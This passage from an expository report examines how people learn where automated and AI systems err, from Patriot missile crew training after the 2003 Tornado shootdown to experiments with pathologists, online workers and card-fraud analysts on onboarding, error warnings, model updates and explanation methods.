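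The gap also made it convenient to call operators' problems "training issues." Hawley found that people often dismissed these problems as isolated ones that schools or units could fix later, and that most never got fixed. Once a problem had that label, nobody had a formal duty to solve it.

Hawley's own warning in 1992 could not have supplied what the trainers lacked. It was an unpublished paper that applied general research on automation to air defence. Hawley recalls that one of the Army's investigators later told him he had predicted everything that happened. But a general warning about trusting machines was not specific enough for instructors to choose which tracks to put in an exercise, whereas they could have used the test results to do so. Patriot's trainers therefore needed access to the testers or their findings, a kind of requirement missing from the *Stakeholder Playbook*'s row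 for trainers.

### What the drills left out

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain why drills suited setting up a battery but not fighting an air battle. Setup follows a fixed sequence, so soldiers can learn it by repetition and an instructor can check each step. The right action in a battle depends on what else is in the sky, but the Army taught air battles in much the same way, so a trainee could pass every step and still be "clueless" about the battle as a whole.

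Drills in which the system's classification is always correct can also teach the wrong lesson, because trainees never practise overruling it and learn that the fast response is the right one. The crew that shot down the Tornado had met a poor training standard. The British inquiry describes the crew as fully trained, but it also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

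Training was also short. Hawley and colleagues estimated from conversations with experts that a US officer could qualify for the control station after about eight months and an enlisted soldier after about nine. Enlisted soldiers spent more than half of their initial course on maintenance. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months, including time served in a unit, and a US air traffic controller handling flights between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Extra months of the same drills would still not have taught US crews when the system was likely to be wrong.

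Hawley and colleagues, drawing on research by Lee and See (2004), recommend teaching operators how reliable the automation is, what causes its errors and which situations bring them on. For the Tornado, that might have meant teaching crews:

- how often, in tests, a track marked as an anti-radiation missile had turned out to be a friendly aircraft
- that the criteria were broad and that a missing identification reply counted towards the classification
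- that a jet with a dead transponder, descending towards a base near the battery, could meet them

This is a global explanation limited to the parts relevant to the decision to fire. A crew could learn it without seeing the program's code.

Adding the 2003 accidents to the exercises isn't enough, because crews may learn to recognise only those two events. Hawley and colleagues treat the accidents as examples of a larger class of surprises. They also doubt that even well-prepared operators could reliably judge when to trust the system, and they call for experiments to test this.

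### Rules and learned models

The AI Incident Database lists the loss of the Tornado. This is reasonable for readers who want to learn about operators, but misleading if it suggests that Patriot had learned its criteria from data. An engineer with the written criteria could have worked out on paper which friendly flights would meet them. The developers of a neural network usually can't do that. They have to find its failures through testing, and retraining may change those failures, so the people who train operators need new information each time.

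Training people to use a learned model poses almost the same organisational problem. Someone has to find the failures and tell the trainers, who have to turn them into exercises. The Army did not get past finding the failures, even though people had written the Patriot system's rules. Failures are harder to find in a learned model, and the other steps are no easier.

Only some uses of AI involve the same time pressure. At Duke, a nurse could read the patient's chart before telephoning, and the physician could examine the patient. A Patriot crew has to recognise a doubtful case almost at once, so rehearsal is far more important.

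### Transponders, codes and radios

Better training might not have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry named eight contributory factors and counted firing doctrine and training together as one of them. The junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The Tornado's identification equipment was arguably the most important factor. The inquiry concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented both the classification and the launch. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any such signal during its mission, and thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. McCarthy, in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this a "presumed fault", which is fair because the inquiry inferred it. US Central Command also attributed the misidentification to the transponder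 and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Other failures had left the crew with little to check the classification against. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. The rules of engagement did not guard against this kind of mistake, and the planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

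The Defense Science Board likewise listed identification as the first of three shortfalls. The second was that air-defence systems shared information poorly. The third was that Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the conditions in Iraq, where crews trained to trust the software faced some 41,000 friendly flights and only nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Board added that the encrypted identification system had already performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

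These causes overlap with training. Suppose, for illustration, that one friendly flight in a hundred had a transponder that failed to reply. That would make 410 such flights against nine missiles, so a missing reply alone would be very poor evidence of an enemy. The flight profile would change those odds, but a crew would need to know how often friendly jets fly that way to judge by how much. A crew that knew about the weak identification system and the broad criteria would have had reason to hesitate.

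However, training could not have supplied the missing codes or the radio, and several other fixes might have saved the Tornado even without better training. Hawley's argument is more convincing as the narrower claim that the Army relied on its crews to catch the system's mistakes but did not teach them what those mistakes looked like.

Training crews to doubt the system also carries a risk. Hawley accepts that operators who trust it too little could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrive at once. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, none of which caused any damage, and the Board judged the missile defence a substantial success. The aim is appropriate reliance, and the system's target categories did not all deserve the same trust. By Hawley's count, US units fired on eleven tracks. Nine were real ballistic missiles, and the only track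 they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

### Training after 2003

The first remedy after the F/A-18 was lost was to restrict the Patriot units' authority to fire, rather than to change their training. They could no longer fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission from the Air Force. They launched no more missiles in that phase of the war and, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

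According to Hawley, the Army then accepted that the system is not always right and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training. Instructors began showing trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification, which is a form of self-explanation. The Army also increased oversight of decisions to fire.

Hawley's team saw soldiers preparing for the software test in about 2006 complete the scheduled training without reaching the required performance. In the test, simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more than the current training standard provided to use the new software, yet the request to release it barely addressed these problems. Hawley also saw organisers rewrite test events to work around what the soldiers couldn't do, which makes a test less likely to reveal the failures trainers need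 to know about.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, noted in its assessment for 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion requires simulations with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A simulation or training exercise that contains only enemies can't show how often a crew would fire on its own side.

Later Army research produced a desktop course to improve crews' firing decisions, particularly those of less experienced soldiers (*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*). Like the cognitive tutorials that Hoffman and colleagues recommend, it aims to teach problem solving rather than a fixed procedure.

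In 2017, Hawley still thought the changes were inadequate. Most were additions to the old courses, and the Army had not made training substantially longer. Crews still made similar mistakes when tests did not follow the script. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient, so units kept losing the people who had learned from experience when to question the system.

US policy requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley says that nobody has clearly defined the term and that in practice it can mean little more than having someone at the console. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. After 35 years with Patriot, he was no longer sure what training would be adequate, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment.

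## Pathologists and experiments on teaching where an AI errs

*Onboarding* is what people learn about a system before they start working with it, and it is the natural place to teach the kind of failures that Patriot training left out. Researchers have asked doctors what they would want from onboarding, and have tested in experiments whether people make better decisions once they know where an AI goes wrong.

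### What the pathologists asked

In *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Interviewing people while they look at predictions is sensible because the Norwegian clinicians could not say what they needed until they saw a prediction they doubted.

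The pathologists wanted much more than the reasons for individual predictions. They mostly asked about the system in general, and they wanted the answers before using it. Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sort these needs into four topics:

| Topic | What the pathologists wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations | How well does it do overall, and on the cases that pathologists themselves find hard? |
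| Functionality | What information does it use? Can it see the patient's history, for example? |
| Medical point of view | Whose diagnoses did it learn from, and does it grade cancer strictly or leniently? |
| Design objective | Did the developers want it to miss as few tumours as possible or to raise few false alarms? Did they mean it to work alone or with a pathologist? |

The pathologists compared this with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. They know the colleague's standards and how well those fit their own habits. If a colleague who usually grades severely calls a biopsy mild, that is more reassuring than the same grade from someone lenient. A pathologist learns such things over years of working together, but on the first day with an AI system she knows none of them.

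The comparison is useful but can mislead, because a model also makes mistakes no colleague would. The Google model learned to associate visual patterns with diagnoses without being trained on the biology behind them, so it might divide a single gland in two and mark one half as cancerous. A pathologist who sees this for the first time may stop trusting the model altogether, even if it is reliable in most other cases.

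These were stated wishes from a small laboratory study, so they resemble the Playbook's desirements. But the topics are more specific than a wish to know a system's "limits", and most concern what to do when the pathologist and the model disagree.

### Questions the developers could not answer

The Google team then wrote onboarding slides for a larger study, in which 20 pathologists graded prostate biopsies with and without the assistant. Several of the pathologists' questions had no ready answer.

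Pathologists wanted to know, for instance, how well the model handled crushed tissue. The team could not tell them, because the people who labelled the data had recorded the cancer grade but not whether the tissue was crushed. Relabelling was expensive, so the team put it off until the model had almost stopped improving and the developers needed the same labels to find out why.

Engineers who had built different parts of the model each knew about some of its stranger mistakes. Someone had to collect this knowledge, so the people who wrote the training material needed access to the engineers, much as Patriot's trainers needed access to the testers.

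The team had the usual performance figures, but pathologists didn't know what to do with them. To decide when to defer to the model on a type of case, pathologists need to know their own accuracy on such cases, and most had never had that information. The engineers had begun comparing the model with general pathologists and found that it was particularly good at telling grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2. The slides presented this as a rule that pathologists who are unsure between 1 and 2 should carefully consider a suggestion of 1 from the assistant, because they might be about to grade too high.

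Seventeen participants gave feedback after the study, and many called this rule the most valuable part of the onboarding. Yet only nine of them brought it up when asked what they remembered, although everyone had received a short weekly summary during the eight weeks of grading. Cai and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two groups:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
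| Recalled the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Did not recall it | 69% | 72% |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant with the assistant but not without it, as one would expect if the rule helped people use the assistant. But the researchers thought of the comparison afterwards and say that it can't establish causation. Conscientious pathologists may both remember slides and use an assistant well. Everyone had also seen the slides, so the study can't show how the pathologists would have done without them.

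### Learning from mistakes without a teacher

People may also learn a system's weaknesses just by using it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn an AI's *error boundary* this way. The error boundary separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong.

The participants, 25 online workers in each condition, played a game in which objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players could not judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting made money on average only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, so scoring well depended on learning where Marvin failed.

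One player worked with a version of the AI, Marvin, that was wrong about every small circle and nothing else. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then made several mistakes on small blue ones before learning to overrule it on those too. After another mistake on a red one, she realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before about round 45. An instructor could have told her the rule in one sentence, and in a clinic each of those mistakes would have been a wrong decision about a patient.

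Players did worse when they had to learn two kinds of failure instead of one, and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin was wrong on only 70% or 85% of the objects in its weak region but never outside it, the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. But when Marvin was also wrong on 15% of the objects outside the region, that share stayed close to half.

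This last result is discouraging because real systems nearly always make some mistakes outside their known weak spots. But the payoffs may exaggerate it. In that condition, accepting Marvin's answer outside the weak region earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a player who had worked out the pattern could still decide accepting wasn't worth the risk. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

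The game did not include any teaching, but it suggests that simple, consistent failures are worth teaching because people can learn and remember them.

### Short warnings about groups of cases

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether telling people about an AI's weaknesses helps. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with short warnings, for example that the model is only 20% accurate for this type of case.

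The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix how often it was right. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but the other 10 came from two groups where it was weak, and it was right on 2 of 5 in one group and 1 of 5 in the other. Warnings appeared only next to those 10 cases.

| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with warnings |
|---|---|---|
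| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Better than people alone, but not significantly better than people with the AI and no warnings |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference from either |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Better than people alone, but not significantly better than people with the AI and no warnings |

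So the warnings did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any task above what people achieved with the AI alone. The paper's claim that such descriptions can significantly improve AI-assisted decisions should be read with some care, because the significant comparisons are with people who had no AI.

The woodpecker task gives the best evidence that the warnings help. People could tell the two kinds apart fairly well without help, did significantly worse when they saw the AI's mostly wrong answers, and recovered when a warning accompanied those answers. Warnings could add little on satellite images, because people were already about 90% accurate without the AI and noticed its mistakes unprompted.

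The fake reviews show that people may not know how to use a warning. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who reversed the AI's answer on every review with more than three exclamation marks would have been right four times in five. Participants with warnings did no better on those reviews than participants without them. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings weren't actionable enough, because people could not tell whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning that also told them to choose the other answer might have worked better.

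The design also gave the warnings an advantage. The researchers told everyone with an AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases. The warnings partly corrected that figure for the group that received them, while the other group went on believing it.

### Average accuracy against a known weak region

We can use the same mix of cases to calculate how much it helps a user to know about a weak region. Suppose a user working alone gets 80% of each type of case right, and on each case she follows either the AI or her own judgment.

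| | Always follows the AI | Always trusts herself | Knows the weak region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary cases | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 cases in the weak region | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Total correct out of 30 | 22 (73%) | 24 (80%) | 27 (90%) |

If she knows only the advertised average of 90%, she should follow the AI every time, because it seems better than she is. She then gets 22 right. If she knows the true average of 73%, she should ignore the AI, and she gets 24 right. She can't tell from either average when to switch. If she knows where the AI is weak, she can follow it on the ordinary cases and trust herself on the rest. She then gets 27 right, more than she or the AI could get alone.

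The gain over always following the AI is the share of cases in the weak region multiplied by the user's advantage there, or 1/3 × (0.80 − 0.30), which is about 17 percentage points. If she too got only three of the ten difficult cases right, she would gain nothing from knowing exactly when to doubt the AI and would still get 22 cases right.

The example is optimistic, because it assumes the user recognises every case in the weak region and always acts on what she knows. But it helps explain why the pathologists needed to know their own weaknesses as well as the model's, and why teaching can work in one task and fail in another.

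### Rules that an algorithm finds

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups themselves, whereas *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses software to find them and write the lessons. An earlier study by some of the same researchers asked participants to describe the weak regions of a simulated AI in their own words. Only half described them accurately, and those who did performed significantly better than the rest. Relying on self-explanation alone is therefore risky, since many people work hard at a pattern and still get it wrong.

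The newer method has three stages.

1. **Find the regions.** The researchers first record how people do without the AI, and when they choose to rely on it. A program places the cases on a kind of map where similar images or texts lie close together. It then searches for neighbourhoods in which people would do better by changing their habits, either by using the AI more or by ignoring it. Each neighbourhood must be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice must suit most of its cases.
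2. **Describe each region in words.** A language model reads captions of cases inside and outside the region and writes a description. The program looks for an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and asks the language model to try again. In one example, the first attempt described highways at night. It missed the fact that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when there are some. After comparison with a busy street, the description became uncongested highways at night.
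3. **Teach by example.** The user tries a case from the region with the AI's answer in view. She learns whether she was right and whether the AI was right. Only then does she see the description of the region, the advice, the accuracy of people and AI there, and more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

This sequence resembles the experiential training that Mueller and colleagues recommend, in which users learn a tool's limits by watching it succeed and fail.

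Mozannar and colleagues tried the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI. The researchers aimed for about fifty people in each condition.

| Average accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
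| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, advice on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a significant improvement even after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). They made no difference on the exam questions. Showing advice next to each question without lessons may have lowered accuracy, but the drop was not significant after correction (p = 0.101).

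The traffic-light result is evidence that teaching can help, and probably stronger evidence than it looks, because the lessons had to improve on information that everyone in the study already had. They had all seen a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on different types of image, such as 62% when there were one to four traffic lights and 90% when there were more than five. The card was a little like the "Model Facts" page that Duke gave its staff with Sepsis Watch.

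It is less clear that the rules themselves caused the improvement. Another group practised with feedback on cases chosen by a rival method, without seeing descriptions of regions, and reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than having no lessons, but the researchers did not report a direct test between the two kinds of training. The 2.2-point gap between them is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so practice alone might account for part of the benefit.

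For the exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues point to the wide performance gap between people and the AI, and to how often GPT-3.5 wrote in its explanations that it could not answer. The worked example also suggests that people who get about half the questions right on their own often can't improve on the AI's answers, even when they learn that it is weak on a subject.

### Teaching the limits of language models

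That null result led Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) to ask, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, whether language models have teachable patterns of failure, whether software can find them, and whether the earlier study had measured the right thing.

A pattern is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's mistakes and if the model is often wrong when the pattern applies. The researchers measured these with two numbers:

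- coverage = the model's mistakes within the group ÷ all of its mistakes
- error ratio = wrong answers within the group ÷ right answers within the group

They need both because a vague pattern such as "complex problem solving" may cover many mistakes but also many correct answers. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model is wrong in at least a third of its attempts.

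Such patterns do exist in a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, where five of the 49 skills met the threshold for GPT-3.5 and together covered 37.6% of its mistakes. Only one skill met it for the newer GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of that model's mistakes. A user of the newer model has less to memorise, but is protected from a smaller share of its mistakes. If this continues as models improve, short lists of weak topics will become less useful, though a comparison of two models on one set of problems is little evidence of a trend.

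Software did not reliably find the patterns the researchers already knew about. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common sometimes came close to identifying these patterns. The method from Mozannar and colleagues did not, so people in the earlier study may have learned inaccurate rules.

Stringham and colleagues also changed the test by asking people to predict whether the model would get a question right. Teaching improved these predictions, but the accuracy of people's final answers again showed no benefit. Which measure is better depends on what the user can do when she doubts the model. A student alone in an exam gains nothing from knowing that the chatbot is bad at a topic if she is bad at it too. At work, the doubt is useful because she could use a calculator, look the answer up or ask a colleague.

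A broader approach is to teach people to question any answer. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students who attended a short workshop on AI regulated their use of a language model better in a science task. The test measured whether they noticed that a suggested prompt left out necessary information, how they judged the model's response and whether they asked a follow-up question. But class schedules determined who took the workshop, so the groups may have differed beforehand, and the test came only two days later. The benefit may not last, as with the pathologists who forgot their rule within eight weeks, so a longer follow-up would be useful.

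Designers can also give users something to check in each answer. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources can help even with a failure nobody has predicted.

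### Failures nobody has found

Onboarding can cover only failures that someone has already found. The Google team could not warn pathologists about crushed tissue until it had labelled crushed tissue, and nobody can be sure which other labels are missing. Users who are given a list of known weaknesses may also assume that everything else is safe.

Cabrera and colleagues report that people who saw warnings on some cases tended to rely more on the AI in the cases without a warning. This helped in their experiment because the AI was right on 95% of the unmarked cases. But if those had included another group of cases on which the AI often erred, and which the developers had missed, the same reliance would have led people to accept more wrong answers. A trainer should therefore explain how the developers looked for failures and which kinds of case they never tested.

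The experiments offer little sign that warnings put people off the AI where it is right. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant change in how much people trusted the AI, and participants who took Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light lessons used its answer more often (25.5% of the time, against 16.5%). In the worked example, a user who responded to a warning by ignoring the AI everywhere would get 24 answers right instead of 27.

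Seeing an AI make an apparent blunder could affect people more than reading about one. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants could revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. When they barely changed their belief after a recommendation that contradicted something they were almost sure of, they revised their belief on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations. People who rarely revise their beliefs were probably more likely to be in that situation in the first place.

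Nearly all of this evidence comes from online workers who had little at stake. A pathologist who has missed a tumour because of an AI, or a missile crew that has read about the Tornado, might react differently to a warning.

### When an update makes the lessons wrong

A lesson about where an AI fails applies to only one version of the AI. Bansal and colleagues, summarising a companion study from the same year, report that a more accurate update can make the user and AI perform worse together. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen.

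Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and an experienced user has learned exactly which ones. She follows it on those 80 and decides the other 20 herself, getting 16 right, for a total of 96. The developers then release a version that is right on 85 cases. It gets 15 of the 20 old failures right but fails on 10 of the 80 where she had learned to trust it. If she still follows it on the same 80 cases and decides the rest herself, she gets 70 of the 80 right and 16 of the other 20. Her total falls to 86, ten fewer than before, even though the new version is more accurate.

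The companion study measured this with a *compatibility* score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers train a new version to avoid mistakes on cases where users have learned to trust the system. This may make the new version less accurate overall, but as the example shows, the user might never have benefited from the extra accuracy.

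According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), people and AI together perform worse after an update, then return to their earlier level as users relearn what to expect. The paper argues that recovery takes longer when users don't understand how the model's reasoning has changed, and that avoidable errors may occur in the meantime. People who were familiar and confident with the old version are most at risk of these errors, so good onboarding can leave users worse prepared for an update than no onboarding would.

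Users may also not realise that they have anything to relearn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study by Zhang and co-authors in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites work by Pareek and co-authors in which just telling users that the model had changed helped repair trust after failures. Such a notice is easy to give, but a pathologist who reads it still doesn't know whether to trust the assistant's grade group 1 results.

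To tell a pathologist where an updated AI errs, somebody has to test the new version on the same types of case as the old one and rewrite the rule describing its errors if the results have changed. Cabrera and colleagues suggest sending users new descriptions with every update. A hospital that builds its own model can schedule this work before it installs an update, but one that buys its model depends on the vendor to announce the change and say which cases it affects.

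## Card-fraud analysts and two tests of the same explanations

Most of the experiments on teaching people where an AI errs used online workers. Two experiments on payment fraud instead tested the same three kinds of explanation on the same three professional analysts. The explanations seemed to help a little in the first experiment but only slowed the analysts down in the second. The analysts' role stayed the same, but the researchers changed the task and how they judged success at it, so the two experiments show how much those choices matter.

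Both experiments are *application-grounded evaluations*, which test explanations with real users doing their real task on real data. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) coined the term and contrasted such tests with those in which lay people do a simplified task, and with automatic checks that involve no people.

### Data, then a score, then reasons

The analysts worked on orders from a large online retailer. A model gave each payment a fraud score, and the system automatically approved payments with low scores and declined those with high ones. The analysts reviewed the payments with scores in between, using details such as the addresses, the items, the buyer's device and the card's history.

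Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, measured what the analysts gained from each extra piece of information. The three analysts reviewed 1,300 past payments in three stages:

1. 200 payments with the transaction data alone
2. 200 payments with the model's score added
3. 900 payments with the score and an explanation of it, 300 for each of three methods

The three methods were SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, all forms of feature attribution. SHAP is the method whose plots had baffled the business team at P6's bank. LIME measures how the score changes across thousands of slightly altered copies of a payment, and TreeInterpreter works only on models built from decision trees. Analysts saw the six inputs that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

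| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

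Half of the payments the researchers chose were fraudulent, so analysts with the score alone did barely better than chance. The explanations seem to recover much of the lost accuracy, but their advantage over the score alone was not statistically significant. Even the drop from 62% to 51% was significant only by the study's lenient 10% threshold (p = 0.08).

The methods also gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their listed inputs. One input appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, so an analyst learns little from it about a particular payment.

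### What the second team changed

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues brought the analysts back to review payments they had not seen. The team, which included Jesus and other researchers from the first study, thought the first design had departed from the analysts' real work in ways that could affect the result.

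| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 50%, by selection | 15%, the actual rate |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Measures of success | Accuracy, related error rates and time | Revenue lost through wrong decisions, and time |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Conditions | Five | The same five, plus two with sham explanations |

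The new measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It weights each decision by the value of the payment:

- Approving a legitimate payment earns the sale plus the customer's future business, which the researchers put at three times the sale, so it is worth four times the payment.
- Blocking a legitimate payment carries a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business. The expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the payment.
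- Approving a fraud costs three times the payment, which covers the lost goods, card-company charges and the risk of attracting more fraudsters.
- Escalating a payment counts as a correct decision but adds ten minutes.

The researchers estimated these figures from sales data and conversations with the analysts. Some are rough. For instance, the team could not tell from the data how often a blocked customer pays with another card, so they assumed half the time.

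### An invented example with unequal costs

In this invented example, two analysts review the same 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of which are fraudulent. With the weights above, each missed fraud costs $300 and each wrongly blocked customer costs $80. The last row shows the outcome if nobody reviewed the payments.

| | Frauds missed | Customers wrongly blocked | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
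| Analyst A | 9 | 5 | 86% | $3,100 |
| Analyst B | 5 | 13 | 82% | $2,540 |
| Approving everything | 15 | 0 | 85% | $4,500 |

A makes fewer mistakes than B but costs the retailer $560 more, because one missed fraud costs almost as much as four blocked customers. Approving everything is more accurate than B's decisions but costs by far the most.

The ranking depends on the weights. If a missed fraud cost only $100, A's errors would cost $1,300 and B's $1,540, so A would be the better analyst. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore recalculated their results with a range of weights, including some that set the cost of a missed fraud at one to six times the payment. No combination of weights produced a significant difference in regret between any of their conditions.

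### Slower decisions and no measurable gain

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Dollar regret | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| Data, score and random inputs | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
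| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

The score alone made analysts about 28 seconds faster and significantly more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce regret. Analysts also escalated fewer payments (2.2%, down from 5.9%), which at ten minutes per escalation accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or regret over the score alone. SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Explanations also added reading time in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a clinical decision-support study in which participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with text and images combined.

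The study included two kinds of sham explanation. One listed six random inputs, and the other listed six irrelevant facts, such as whether the amount contained the digit 4. Analysts noticed and rated the information much lower, but they decided about as well as they did with genuine explanations.

The analysts' confidence was no better a guide to the quality of their decisions. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, which had the highest regret of any condition. The difference in regret could be due to chance, but the extra confidence did not come with better decisions. Researchers who had measured only satisfaction with the explanations would have recommended LIME.

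Amarasinghe and colleagues exaggerate how much their findings on explanations differ from those of the first study when they call their conclusion drastically different. In the peer-reviewed version of 2024, they write that the earlier team attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The first study found a hint of a benefit, while the second found no sign of one and showed more clearly that the explanations took analysts more time.

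The bigger reversal was in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in the first study and raised it in the second. The analysts' expectations may be part of the reason. When they could see the score in the first study, they approved about 77% of payments, which is far too many when half are fraudulent but reasonable when 15% are. But the second team changed several things at once, and the analysts had more practice by then, so we can't tell from the two studies which change mattered most.

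### Stand-in tasks and stand-in people

Professionals are expensive and busy, so researchers often recruit people online and give them an easier task. A common task is predicting what the AI will decide. Hardly anyone has to do this at work, though it seems a sensible test of whether participants understand the AI.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this stand-in task with the decision it stands for. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the stand-in task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 other people judged the meals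 themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in task: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Stand-in task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the stand-in task would have found no difference in performance between the explanations. Asking people doing the actual task which explanation they preferred would have led the designer to choose the ingredient list, which made those people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

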